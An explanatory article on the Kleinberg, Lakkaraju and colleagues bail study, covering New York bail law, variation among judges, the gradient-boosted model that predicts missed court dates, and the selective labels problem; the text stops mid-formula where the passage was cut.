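# Judge variability and irrelevant influences in bail decisions: what machine predictions revealed

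## The bail decision and the New York court records

Bail lets an arrested person go free until the case ends, on some promise or security that they will return to court. Police in the United States make more than 10 million arrests a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait at home or in jail. Cases often take months, so the decision matters a good deal to the defendant. Judges who hear similar cases do not all decide the same way.

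*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to find out how well judges make bail decisions. Using five years of New York City court records, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss a court date, then compared the judges' decisions with those predictions. An earlier version with the same title was a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Jon Kleinberg at Cornell and Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec at Stanford were computer scientists, while Jens Ludwig at the University of Chicago and Sendhil Mullainathan at Harvard were economists. The paper reflects the economists' influence, since by the researchers' account most of their work began after the algorithm had produced its predictions.

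The researchers asked whether judges rank defendants well by risk, so that the people they jail are the ones most likely to miss court, and, if not, why. They concluded that judges often rank defendants badly. They were less sure why, but judges seem to react to things that don't help predict what the defendant will do.

### What happens at the hearing

In New York, the bail hearing takes place at arraignment, the defendant's first appearance before a judge. The judge may release the defendant on recognizance, which requires only a promise to return to court. The judge may instead set money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to be released and may lose by failing to return. The third option is remand, which means jail without the option of bail.

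Some courts require the full bail amount in cash or property, while others accept a deposit of perhaps 10%. In some places a private bail bondsman will help post the bond for a fee. Courts can also attach conditions to a release, such as electronic monitoring. New York City had fewer bondsmen and fewer supervised release programmes than most places. Phillips (2012), in *New York City's Bail System*, compared it with other large American cities and found sharp contrasts in release rates, types of release and bail amounts. These differences call for some caution in applying New York results elsewhere, and Kleinberg and his co-authors repeated their analysis on national data partly for this reason.

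The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation that interviews defendants for the courts, publishes yearly statistics on how often judges chose each option. Its *Annual Report 2009* (Phillips, 2010) covers a year within the study period. Among cases that continued past arraignment, judges released the defendant on recognizance in 67%, set bail in 32% and remanded the defendant in 1%.

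Judges almost never ordered jail outright, so defendants usually ended up there because they had not paid bail. The median bail was $2,000, and defendants paid at arraignment in only 10% of the cases with bail set. Even when bail was $500 or less, they paid at arraignment in only 16% of cases. Others paid later, or a judge later released them without payment. But in 46% of the bail cases that stayed in the lower criminal court, the defendant was still in jail when the case ended. The figure was 41% when bail was $500 or less.

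When the court records show a defendant as detained, it usually means that a judge set bail and the defendant could not pay it. Peter Kiers, the agency's acting director, said in Ferri and Phillips (2016), *Annual Report 2015*, that most people in the city's jails were there because they were too poor to post bail.

A judge who sets bail predicts both whether the defendant will return to court and how much money the defendant can raise. Kleinberg and colleagues treat these as a single decision, whether to release the defendant, which makes the judges harder to evaluate. A judge who assessed the risk correctly but misjudged what the defendant could pay may appear to have misjudged the risk. The simplification also leaves the algorithm without an option that judges have, which is to set bail so that the defendant has a financial reason to return.

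Wrongly jailing a defendant and wrongly releasing one both do harm. The average jail stay in New York City was about two months, and jailing one person cost on the order of $30,000 a year. The working paper cites research which finds that detention raises the chance of a finding of guilt and lowers later employment. When weighing the harm from release, New York's judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date.

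### A prediction, and of what

The judge at a bail hearing is legally supposed to act on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. Questions of guilt and punishment come later.

The researchers chose bail because the decision depends on a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), an earlier article that three of them wrote with Ziad Obermeyer, distinguishes two kinds of policy problem. In its first example, a policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In the second, a policymaker who sees clouds is deciding whether to take an umbrella, already knows what an umbrella does, and needs only a forecast. Bail is like the umbrella decision because the judge knows that a person in jail cannot flee and has to predict whether that person would flee if released. Sentencing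 is different because the judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, so predicting reoffending more accurately than the judge would not show that the sentences were wrong.

In most of the country, bail judges must predict both whether a defendant will return to court and whether the defendant will commit a new crime in the meantime, but New York judges were to consider only the first. LegalFix's *Application for Securing Order; Rules of Law and Criteria Controlling Determination* (2019) reproduces the state's statute, which required the court to consider the control "necessary to secure his court attendance when required". The statute listed the factors the court had to take into account as evidence of whether the defendant would return: character and mental condition, employment and money, family ties and length of residence, and any criminal record. Justia's *2018 New York Laws*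 (2018) shows that this wording stayed in force until January 1, 2020, so it covers the whole study period.

New York judges could not consider public safety when deciding on release, except in certain domestic violence cases, according to an indicator report by the City of New York. The NYU Center on the Administration of Criminal Law (2017) counted New York among four states that did not allow preventive detention, the jailing of people before trial for the danger they pose. The 2020 reform ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2022), but left court attendance at the centre of the law, where it had been for decades, according to the Center for Court Innovation (2021).

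The narrow standard helps researchers because it concerns a single outcome, which the courts record. But judges may not have kept to it. A judge who quietly jailed people for seeming dangerous would score badly on a test of flight risk alone, even without making a mistake by the judge's own standards.

The study uses "crime" as shorthand for its outcome, which is misleading because in the New York data it means failure to appear, or missing a required court date before the case ended. In the national data it means either a missed date or a new arrest. Missing a date can lead to a new charge, but often it is not a crime. New York's law, as given on the State Senate's page *Bail jumping in the third degree*, covers only people who neither appear on the day nor return voluntarily within thirty days. Phillips found that 60% of defendants who missed a date in 2009 were back within 30 days. Counting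 only those who stayed away longer cut the failure rate from 14% of cases to 6%. Most of the "crimes" in the New York data were therefore missed dates by people who forgot, got the day wrong or lost their nerve, and who returned within a month.

### What the judge sees and what the data contain

The judge sees the charges, the defendant's criminal history (the "rap sheet") and the defendant, who is usually still wearing the clothes they were arrested in. New York judges also had a recommendation from the Criminal Justice Agency, whose staff interviewed most defendants in the hours between arrest and arraignment.

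The recommendation has a long history. In 1961 the Vera Foundation's Manhattan Bail Project set out to test whether defendants with strong ties to the community would come back without paying bail. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld evaluated the resulting scheme in 1974. He found that judges often followed the recommendations, and that defendants whom they released in spite of a negative one missed court more often. The version in use during the study period dates from June 2003 and has six items, which Ferri and Phillips set out with their points:

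| Item | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Working telephone | +1 | −2 |
| Address in the New York City area | +3 if staff verify it, otherwise 0 | −2 |
| Full-time work, school or training | +1 | −1 |
| Expects someone to come to the arraignment | +1 | −1 |
| No earlier bench warrant | +5 | −5 |
| No other open case | +1 | −1 |

A bench warrant is the order a judge issues when a defendant fails to appear in court. A total of 7 or more points earned a recommendation for release, 3 to 6 meant moderate risk, and anything lower meant "not recommended". The fifth item outweighed the rest, since a defendant with a single old warrant and full marks on everything else got only 2 points and was therefore "not recommended".

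Crude as it is, the checklist does sort people. In 2009 the share of cases with a missed date was 8% among released defendants whom the agency recommended, 13% among moderate risks and 22% among those it did not recommend. Judges paid it some attention, though they still granted release on recognizance in 45% of the continuing cases in the "not recommended" group. The judges whom the researchers put up against their algorithm were thus already getting some statistical help. (The New York City Criminal Justice Agency has since replaced the checklist with an eight-factor assessment.)

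The researchers' data contain much, but not all, of the information the judge sees. They include the current offense, the defendant's age, and the criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. When a defendant faces several charges, the data include details of only the most serious one, while the judge sees the full list. Age is the only demographic fact the algorithm uses, so race is not an input.

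These are the recorded features of a case, usually written *x*. Everything else that may affect the judge is an unrecorded feature, such as the defendant's demeanour or whatever the judge picks up from a lawyer's plea or a relative in the gallery. Unrecorded features also include the judge's own mood, even though it has nothing to do with the defendant.

Economists call a factor "unobserved" when it is missing from the data, even if the judge saw it. The judge sees the defendant's demeanour, for example, but the researchers can't, because no clerk wrote it down.

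Seeing the defendant can improve a judge's decision or make it worse, depending on whether these unrecorded features help predict who will flee. If a defendant keeps glancing at the door, and that really is a sign of someone about to run, the judge knows something that no algorithm could learn from the files, and a decision that looks odd on paper may be wise. But if a torn shirt puts the judge off, and people in torn shirts return to court as reliably as anyone else, seeing the defendant makes the decision worse. The files can't distinguish the two cases, because they show only that the judge departed from what the recorded features would suggest, not why.

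### The records

The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services and the Office of Court Administration supplied the data, which cover every arrest in New York City between November 1, 2008 and November 1, 2013, a total of 1,460,462 cases. The researchers excluded nearly half of these cases because they involved no bail decision.

In 272,381 cases the police had issued a desk appearance ticket, a written notice to come to court on a later day, and released the person from the station. Another 295,314 cases ended at arraignment. In 131,731 more, the court adjourned the case "in contemplation of dismissal", so there was no decision to make about jail or release. About 3,000 others were duplicates. That left 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide on release. These cases don't represent everyone arrested in New York, because the police and the courts had already filtered out many of the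 minor ones.

The researchers then put 203,338 of these cases into what they call a "lock box", to stay untouched until the final draft of the paper. Repeatedly adjusting a model while looking at the same test cases can fit it to the quirks of those cases, which makes the results look better than they are. The lock box holds every case of some randomly chosen judges, a random sample of the other judges' cases, and the last six months of the data. A final check on it would therefore include some judges and a period that were absent from the working data. The working data consisted of the remaining 554,689 cases.

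Most defendants in the New York court records were men (83.2%), and most were African-American (48.8%) or Hispanic (33.3%). Police had arrested 36.2% for a violent offence, 25.5% for a drug offence and 17.1% for a property offence. Nearly two-thirds of the violent offences, though, were simple assaults.

Of these defendants, 73.6% were released before their cases ended. Among those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were re-arrested, mostly for less serious offenses; 3.7% were re-arrested for a violent crime, and 1.9% for murder, rape or robbery. The records contain no such outcomes for the 26.4% who stayed in jail, roughly 146,000 cases, because jailed defendants had no chance to skip court.

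## How much judges differ when they hear similar cases

New York's judges released 73.6% of defendants overall, but some released far more than others. The difference comes partly from the judges themselves and partly from their cases, since a judge who happens to hear more robberies will release fewer people.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They divide it into three kinds, summarised in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when one judge is hard on thieves and another on drunk drivers. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

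Suppose two judges each estimate three defendants' chances of missing court, and both jail anyone whose chance they put above 25%. That cut-off is their risk threshold.

| | Adams | Brown | Clark | Average | Goes to jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A on Monday | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | Clark |
| Judge B | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% | Adams and Clark |
| Judge A on Friday | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | Brown |

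Judge B's average is ten points above Judge A's, which is level noise. If each of Judge B's estimates were ten points lower, the averages would match. Judge B would then have Adams at 30%, Brown at 10% and Clark at 20%, and would jail only Adams, while Judge A on Monday jails only Clark. Their release rates would be identical, but they would still disagree about whom to jail, which is pattern noise. Judge A's change of mind about Brown and Clark between Monday and Friday is occasion noise, and it doesn't change Judge A's release rate.

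So release rates show only part of the disagreement between judges. They also don't show why one judge is harsher than another. Judge B might have made the same estimates as Judge A but jailed everyone whose estimate was above 15%, and the court records would show only that Judge B jailed more people.

Kleinberg and colleagues use "noise" more narrowly than the book does, to mean anything that affects a judge's decision but doesn't help predict what the defendant will do. If one judge notices a real warning sign that another misses, their disagreement is noise by the book's definition but not by the narrower one.

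### Fifty judges and the same files

The most direct way to measure disagreement among judges is to give many of them the same case. The federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tested themselves this way in 1974. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that 50 judges, including all 43 active ones, each received about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on people awaiting sentence. The first twenty came from real cases, with names and places changed, that the researchers chose as typical of the courts' work.

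The judges disagreed a great deal. In a case from the extortion and racketeering category, sentences ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery case, they ran from 5 years to 18. In each of these two cases, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so the ranges were not produced by a few outliers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. In 12 of those, at least six judges chose prison and at least six did not.

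To see whether some judges were consistently tough and others consistently soft, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges in each of the thirteen cases with the most sentences, from 1 for the harshest to 50 for the most lenient. Only three judges were consistent, two of them harsh and one lenient. The judge with the third-harshest average gave the most severe sentence in at least one case and ranked 47th in another. Most judges had average ranks near the middle, but nearly all of those were among the ten harshest in one case and the ten most lenient in another. The judges differed far more in how they responded to particular cases, which the book calls pattern noise, than in their average severity, which it calls level noise.

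Some of what looks like pattern noise may be occasion noise, though. The researchers defined disparity to exclude changes in a judge's mood, but each judge sentenced each file only once. A judge's severity toward a particular forger could therefore reflect a considered view about forgery or a bad mood that day.

The disagreement had no obvious explanation. Judges with more experience on the federal bench disagreed about as much as newer ones. In the Eastern District of New York, judges routinely discussed their sentences with two colleagues before imposing them, and all ten participants had done so for at least two years. They still disagreed widely when they worked alone on the test files. The researchers also wrote two versions of each of ten further cases, changing a single fact such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or stood trial. Judges reacted differently to some of these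 facts. Asked how heroin addiction would alter one drug seller's sentence, 15 of 43 judges would have changed nothing, 5 would have cut the sentence, 1 would have raised it and 12 would have sent the defendant for observation. But resolving these differences would have narrowed the overall range of sentences only slightly.

Judges may be less careful when nobody will go to prison. Partridge and Eldridge accepted this, described the exercise as a game, and noted that a few of the sentences were unlawful. But every judge worked from an identical file, whereas in real courts probation officers also differ in how they describe similar people. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment gave a reasonably good picture of the courtroom. William Austin and Thomas Williams found similar spreads in a 1977 survey of the same type. The 47 judges they surveyed gave sentences for one burglary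 that ran from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison, according to Econlib's review of *Noise*.

These numbers don't apply to bail, because part of the variation must come from disagreement about what punishment is for. New York's bail judges had a narrower question to decide, which left less room for principled disagreement, though still some, since the law did not say how much risk was too much.

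### Real cases and the luck of the draw

Courts do not normally have many judges decide the same case, so researchers who use real decisions have to compare judges who heard different defendants. They need some reason to think those defendants were alike.

Asylum claims allow a fair comparison between judges, because a clerk assigns them to judges at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and compared judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Those two judges are the extremes of a court with about two dozen, so the gap between them is a poor guide to how much a typical pair differs. But half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above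 or below the court's average. If the average were 40%, for example, those judges would have granted fewer than 20% or more than 60% of claims.

The disparities between asylum judges later grew, according to *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a report by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains government records. The report notes that asylum decisions should vary to some extent, because the merits of the claims do. In federal sentencing, the average prison sentences of seven judges in the Orlando courthouse differed by more than 80 months, according to TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*. A gap of that size suggests that the judges themselves differed, but if one of them got most of the serious drug cases, the gap overstates how much.

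### Measuring leniency

A judge's leniency is the share of defendants the judge releases, compared with colleagues who hear similar cases. Researchers calculate it in several ways. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) compares a judge's rate of release without bail for each type of crime with the rate among other judges in the region. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) gives a common formula based on how often judges set cash bail, which in simplified form is:

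Z = (judge's rate of setting bail, leaving out this defendant) − (court's rate, leaving out this defendant)

Suppose a judge set bail in 41 of 101 cases, including the defendant's, and the whole court set bail in 301 of 1,001. Without the defendant's case, the rates are 40% and 30%, so Z is 10 percentage points and the judge is stricter than the court. Excluding the defendant's case keeps the decision in it from affecting the measure used to help explain that decision.

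Kleinberg and colleagues used a simpler method. They grouped the New York cases into cells by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, so all the Monday cases at a Brooklyn courthouse in February 2009 would form one cell. They kept the 577 of 1,628 cells that had at least five judges. These cells held 313,601 cases in total and averaged 12.9 judges each. Within each cell, they calculated each judge's release rate and used it to divide the cases into fifths, from those heard by the most lenient judges to those heard by the strictest.

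Each case went to whichever judge was working in the courtroom at the time, rather than to one chosen by lottery. The researchers argue that, within a cell, this was close to random, because the defendants on one Monday in a given month are on average like those on another. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. This assumption would fail if, for example, court staff steered difficult defendants towards strict judges, so the researchers tested the assumption.

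The researchers first reduced each defendant's recorded features to one number, a predicted failure rate. They calculated it with a regression, which finds the weights on age, charge, criminal record and other features that best fit the missed court dates. If caseloads are alike, the average predicted rate should be about the same for lenient and strict judges. The researchers used the F-statistic to measure how far it differed between the leniency fifths in each cell. This statistic is larger when the differences between groups are large relative to those within them.

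Some difference will always arise by chance, so the researchers estimated how much to expect. They randomly shuffled the leniency labels among the cases in each cell, which broke any real link between defendants and judges, and recalculated the F-statistic. They did this 1,000 times per cell. The cell's p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a larger F-statistic than the real data. If 400 shuffles did, the p-value is 0.4 and the real difference is not unusual. A p-value of 0.003, from only three such shuffles, would suggest that someone was sorting the defendants among judges.

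With 577 cells, a few low p-values will occur by chance. Systematic sorting would produce many more, but the researchers found no such excess, either citywide or within individual boroughs. The averages could have matched even if strict judges got more of the very risky defendants, so the researchers repeated the test on the share of high-risk defendants in each caseload and got similar results.

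This is good evidence, but it covers only recorded features. If an officer sent visibly agitated defendants to a particular judge, and agitation was unrelated to charge, age or record, the test would miss it. Data can also pass as a whole when parts of it would fail. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) used data on Philadelphia bail magistrates to test the full set of assumptions economists make when they use leniency to estimate the effects of detention. The pooled data passed, but three of the four offence types failed when tested separately. Those assumptions go beyond similar caseloads, so the failures don't show that Philadelphia's caseloads were unbalanced. They also aren't direct evidence about New York, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on a single citywide result.

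### The gaps in New York

The release rates of the five groups were as follows.

| Fifth of cases, by judge's leniency | Released | Below the most lenient fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | 82.9% | – |
| Second | 76.3% | 6.6 points |
| Third | 73.3% | 9.6 points |
| Fourth | 69.4% | 13.5 points |
| Strictest | 60.6% | 22.3 points |

Out of 100 similar defendants, the most lenient judges would jail about 17 and the strictest about 39. If the 17 are all among the 39, whether a defendant is jailed depends on the judge for 22 people. If the judges also disagree about who is risky, it depends on the judge for more than 22, because the strict judges would release some of the people whom the lenient judges would jail.

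The table may overstate the lasting differences between judges, because a judge typically heard only several dozen cases in a cell. Over 60 cases, a judge who releases 74% of defendants in the long run will have a rate more than five points above or below that about a third of the time, purely because of which defendants turned up. Even thirteen identical judges would therefore appear to divide into a lenient group and a strict one. Occasion noise also affects the fifths, since a judge's rate for one month partly reflects the judge's moods that month. Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, finds that even football results shift asylum decisions.

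Pattern noise is harder to see in these data. When Kleinberg and colleagues divided defendants into twenty groups by predicted risk, they found no group in which stricter judges released more people than lenient ones did. They took this to mean that judges largely agree on how to rank defendants by their recorded features. This seems to conflict with the Second Circuit results, where hardly any judge was consistently strict. But the New York comparison pools many judges in each fifth and many kinds of defendant in each risk group, so one judge's strictness toward burglars could cancel out another's toward drug sellers. It therefore can't rule out a good deal of disagreement about individual defendants.

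*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) simulates a quota for New York that would require judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. This would remove most of the level noise, the variation in judges' overall release rates. But each judge would still choose whom to release, so two judges could meet the quota and jail different people.

The New York gaps are strong evidence that similar people were treated differently, even after some allowance for chance. They don't show which judges were right, because strict and lenient judges may disagree about how serious a missed court date is compared with two months in jail. Nor do the gaps show that anyone misjudged risk. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, both might rank defendants perfectly by risk, with the stricter judge also jailing the next-riskiest 10%. Or both might be picking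 people to jail at random. The gap would be ten points either way. Only what the released defendants went on to do can distinguish the two explanations, so Kleinberg and his co-authors went on to use differences in leniency to test the judges' accuracy.

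## How the algorithm predicts missed court dates

To test how well judges ranked defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues needed their own estimate of how likely each defendant was to miss court. They used a standard machine learning method and did not try to improve it. The algorithm used about fifty variables covering the charge, the defendant's criminal record and age, which was the only demographic information included.

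The algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes, so it could train only on defendants who had been released. The researchers randomly assigned 221,876 of the 554,689 cases in their working sample to training, a similar number to a later simulation, and 110,938 to testing. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, so roughly 163,000 of the training cases had an outcome to learn from. The model can make predictions for any defendant, but nobody can directly check its predictions for those whom judges jailed.

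### Trees that correct earlier trees

The model consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same prediction.

An invented tree with two splits can serve as an example. The first split separates defendants who have missed a court date before from those who haven't. If 8% of those who haven't go on to miss court, everyone in that group gets a predicted risk of 8%. The second split uses age to divide only the people who have missed a date before, so age doesn't affect anyone else's prediction. If 40% of those under 30 and 25% of the older ones miss court, those percentages become their predicted risks.

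A single small decision tree makes crude predictions. It assigns a 40% risk of missing court to everyone under 30 with a previous missed date, whatever the charge. Suppose a third of them face drug charges and miss court 50% of the time, while the rest miss it 35% of the time. The prediction is then 10 percentage points too low for the drug cases and 5 points too high for the others.

Boosting adds a second tree, fitted to these errors instead of to the original outcomes, and applies only a fraction of that tree's correction, known as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the drug cases move from 40% to 41% and the others to 39.5%. Each later tree fits the errors that remain, and the final prediction is the sum of all these steps. In practice, the steps apply to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. In *Greedy function approximation*, Friedman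 (2001) described this method, gradient boosting, as especially suitable for "less than clean data". Court files fit that description.

The algorithm also needs a way of scoring its errors, called a loss function. The one the researchers used is

L = −[*y* log *m*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *m*(*x*))]

Here *y* is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 otherwise, and *m*(*x*) is the risk the model predicts from the recorded features *x*. If the model predicts a 10% risk, the loss is 0.11 when the defendant returns to court and 2.30 when the defendant doesn't. More confident mistakes produce larger losses, so if the model predicts a 1% risk and the defendant doesn't return, the loss is 4.61.

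This loss function also gives the lowest average loss when the predicted probability matches the true rate. Suppose 20 of 100 similar defendants miss court. Predicting 20% for all of them gives an average loss of 0.50, while predicting 10% gives 0.54 and predicting 40% gives 0.59.

### Deciding when to stop

With enough trees, the model could overfit, matching its training cases almost perfectly but predicting new ones poorly. For example, if the only three 43-year-olds in the training data with a fraud charge and two old warrants all missed court, a very detailed model would predict a risk near 100% for the next such person. To limit overfitting, the researchers had to choose how deep to make each tree, how many trees to add and how high to set the learning rate.

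The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to choose how complex the model should be. They split the training data into five parts, fitted the model on four of them with various settings, and measured the loss on the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different part each time. More complexity usually reduces the loss on the left-out part at first, then increases it as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researchers chose the settings with the lowest loss, refitted the model on all the training data, and measured its performance on the 110,938 test cases.

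### How accurate the predictions were

The most common measure of a model like this is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The New York model scored 0.707, so it would rank about seven in ten such pairs correctly.

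That is respectable but not remarkable. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* cites a review of 12 machine learning models of reoffending whose AUCs averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. The comparison is rough because reoffending is a different outcome. The New York figure also covers only people whom judges had released. Judges had already jailed many defendants with the worst records, which left a more uniform group and probably made it harder to tell its members apart.

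The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the researchers also checked whether the predictions were calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% miss court. They sorted the test cases into 1,000 equal-sized groups by predicted risk and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of its released defendants who missed court. The two matched closely across nearly the whole range. A model that gave every released defendant the overall failure rate of 15.2% would also be calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. This model did distinguish them, placing a large group at low risk and a small one above 50%.

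### The riskiest 1%

Judges' decisions partly matched the model's predictions. Judges released more than 90% of the defendants at the low end of predicted risk, where most defendants were, and a smaller share as predicted risk rose. But at the high end the release rate levelled off well above zero.

Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, whose average predicted risk was 62.6%. Those released failed to appear 56.3% of the time, nearly four times the rate for all released defendants, so judges had mostly not picked out people who looked risky on paper but were visibly reliable in court. Police also re-arrested 62.7% of them before their cases ended, compared with 25.8% of all released defendants, and 4.8% were re-arrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9%.

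The observed rate was about six points below the prediction, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce in a group of 818 people. One possible reason is that the highest predictions in any set tend to include some that are too high. Another is that judges had some useful private information and released the somewhat safer members of the group. If so, the information didn't help them much, since more than half of the people they released still missed court.

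Courts need predictions about future cases, so the researchers trained a version of the model on cases from 2008 to 2012 and tested it on cases from 2013. The riskiest 1% of released defendants failed to appear 62.7% of the time, so the finding held up on later cases. When the researchers ran the original analysis borough by borough, the figure was 53.6%, which suggests that the result doesn't come from one borough with unusually poor attendance.

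New York's judges already had the Criminal Justice Agency's six-item checklist, but it was much worse than the model at identifying high-risk defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the two using "lift", a group's failure rate divided by the overall rate. In non-felony cases, defendants whom the checklist did not recommend for release had a lift of 1.57, while the model's riskiest 1% had a lift of about 3.7. This comparison favors the model because the "not recommended" group is much larger than 1% and so can't be as extreme. A fairer comparison is with the model's riskiest quarter, who failed to appear 30.5% of the time, a lift of about 2.

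### Would a simpler model have done as well?

To see which features mattered, the researchers approximated the model's predictions with a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Each earlier missed court date added about 2 points to the predicted risk, and each additional year of age subtracted about 0.3 points. A drug charge added about 2 points and a gun charge subtracted about 2, so the predicted risk of missing court did not simply rise with the seriousness of the charge.

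The formula accounted for only about half of the variation in the predictions. The rest came from patterns that fixed weights can't capture, such as age mattering only for people who had missed a court date long ago. Those patterns might have been real or the result of overfitting.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each feature a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. They used the algorithm and the regression to identify the riskiest released defendants in the test data, then compared how often each group had missed court.

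| Riskiest share | Overlap between the two methods | Failure rate, flagged by both | Flagged only by the trees | Flagged only by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.6% | 60.8% | 54.4% | 40.0% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 48.3% | 40.9% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 65.9% | 41.3% | 34.7% | 25.3% |
| 25% | 72.9% | 32.7% | 24.5% | 16.1% |

The two methods' lists of the riskiest 1% of defendants had fewer than a third of their names in common. Defendants flagged only by the trees missed court 54.4% of the time, against 40.0% for those flagged only by the regression, so the extra patterns the trees found were at least largely real. As the lists grew to include lower-risk defendants, they overlapped more and the gap between their overall failure rates shrank. In the riskiest quarter, all the defendants flagged by the trees missed court 30.5% of the time on average, against 28.2% for all those flagged by the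 regression.

In their working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the trees' gains over the judges, measured in fewer missed dates or fewer people jailed, were 25% larger than the regression's. The regression would therefore still have delivered about four-fifths of the benefit, so the case against the judges doesn't depend much on using a sophisticated algorithm.

### Why accuracy doesn't show that judges err

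None of these figures measures how good the judges are, so we can't tell from them whether the algorithm would improve on the judges' decisions. Imagine two courts that each release 50 of 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released. In the first court, the judge ranks defendants perfectly by risk and jails the riskier half, so even a very accurate model can't improve on the judge's decisions. In the second court, the judge tosses a coin, so about 10 of the 20 go free and miss court. If that court instead jailed the half that a poor model rated riskier, and that half contained only 12 of the 20, the number who miss court would still fall to 8.

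The AUC compares the model's prediction *m*(*x*) with the outcome *y*. Evaluating the judge would require comparing *m*(*x*) with the judge's own estimate of risk, *h*(*x*, *z*), which may depend on private information *z* as well as the recorded features *x*. The researchers assume that a judge releases a defendant when this estimate is below some threshold *h*\*. Court records include the release decision but not the estimate or the threshold.

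So the riskiest 1% could have gone free for a reason that involves no mistake. Their judges may have known they were risky and set a high threshold. If a judge cares only about missed dates and the harm of jail, it makes sense to jail someone when

risk of missing court × harm of a missed date > harm of jail

The threshold for jailing someone is the harm of jail divided by the harm of a missed date. A judge who thinks two months in jail does 70% as much harm as a missed date has a threshold of 70%, and should release most of the riskiest 1%. A judge who thinks jail does more harm than a missed date should never jail anyone to prevent one. That view is defensible, because most people who missed a date in New York were back within a month.

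The judges' decisions are hard to reconcile with a threshold near 60%, though. Fewer than 2% of defendants had a predicted risk near that level, so judges who used such a threshold and went by the recorded features would have jailed almost nobody. New York's judges jailed 26.4%, including some people from the low end of predicted risk. Differences in how strict the judges were don't explain this either. If each judge had ranked defendants as the model did but used a different threshold, releases and detentions would overlap across the whole range of risk only if some judges released nearly everyone and others jailed nearly everyone. Actual release rates were much closer together, from 82.9% in the most lenient fifth of judges to 60.6% in the strictest.

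The judges may have had information that the algorithm lacked. Perhaps the people they jailed despite a low predicted risk had given some sign in court that they would flee, and the high-risk people they jailed were even riskier than the high-risk people they released. A single judge's records can't rule this out, because they don't show whether the people that judge jailed would have missed court if released.

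## Comparing judges with the algorithm when jailed defendants have no outcomes

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the judges' decisions that researchers want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), a team that included the New York study's researchers, named this difficulty in the title of their paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the outcome that a machine learning model learns to predict, and the labels here are selective because they exist only for defendants whom judges release.

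Banks and employers have the same problem. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a firm never learns how the people it didn't hire would have performed. Psychologists had compared human predictions with statistical rules for decades before the New York study, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that those researchers largely ignored the missing outcomes. This makes it hard to know how far to trust their comparisons.

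### The gang-tattoo example

Researchers can fill in each missing outcome using similar defendants whom judges released, a method called imputation. Kleinberg and colleagues use gang tattoos to show how this can go wrong. Suppose judges know that young defendants with a certain tattoo are very likely to miss court, so they never release them. The researchers' data include age but not tattoos.

Say 100 young defendants look identical on paper. Twenty have the tattoo, and 12 of those would miss court if released. Of the other 80, 8 would. Judges release the 80 and jail the 20, so the recorded failure rate is 10%. A researcher who applies that rate to the jailed defendants will expect 2 of them to miss court, when the true number is 12. The researcher will then predict 10 missed court dates if all 100 are released, when there would be 20.

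The published version of the study by Kleinberg and colleagues expresses this in a simple model. A defendant's expected outcome, meaning the chance of missing court if released, is

E[*y* | *x*, *z*] = *x* + *z*

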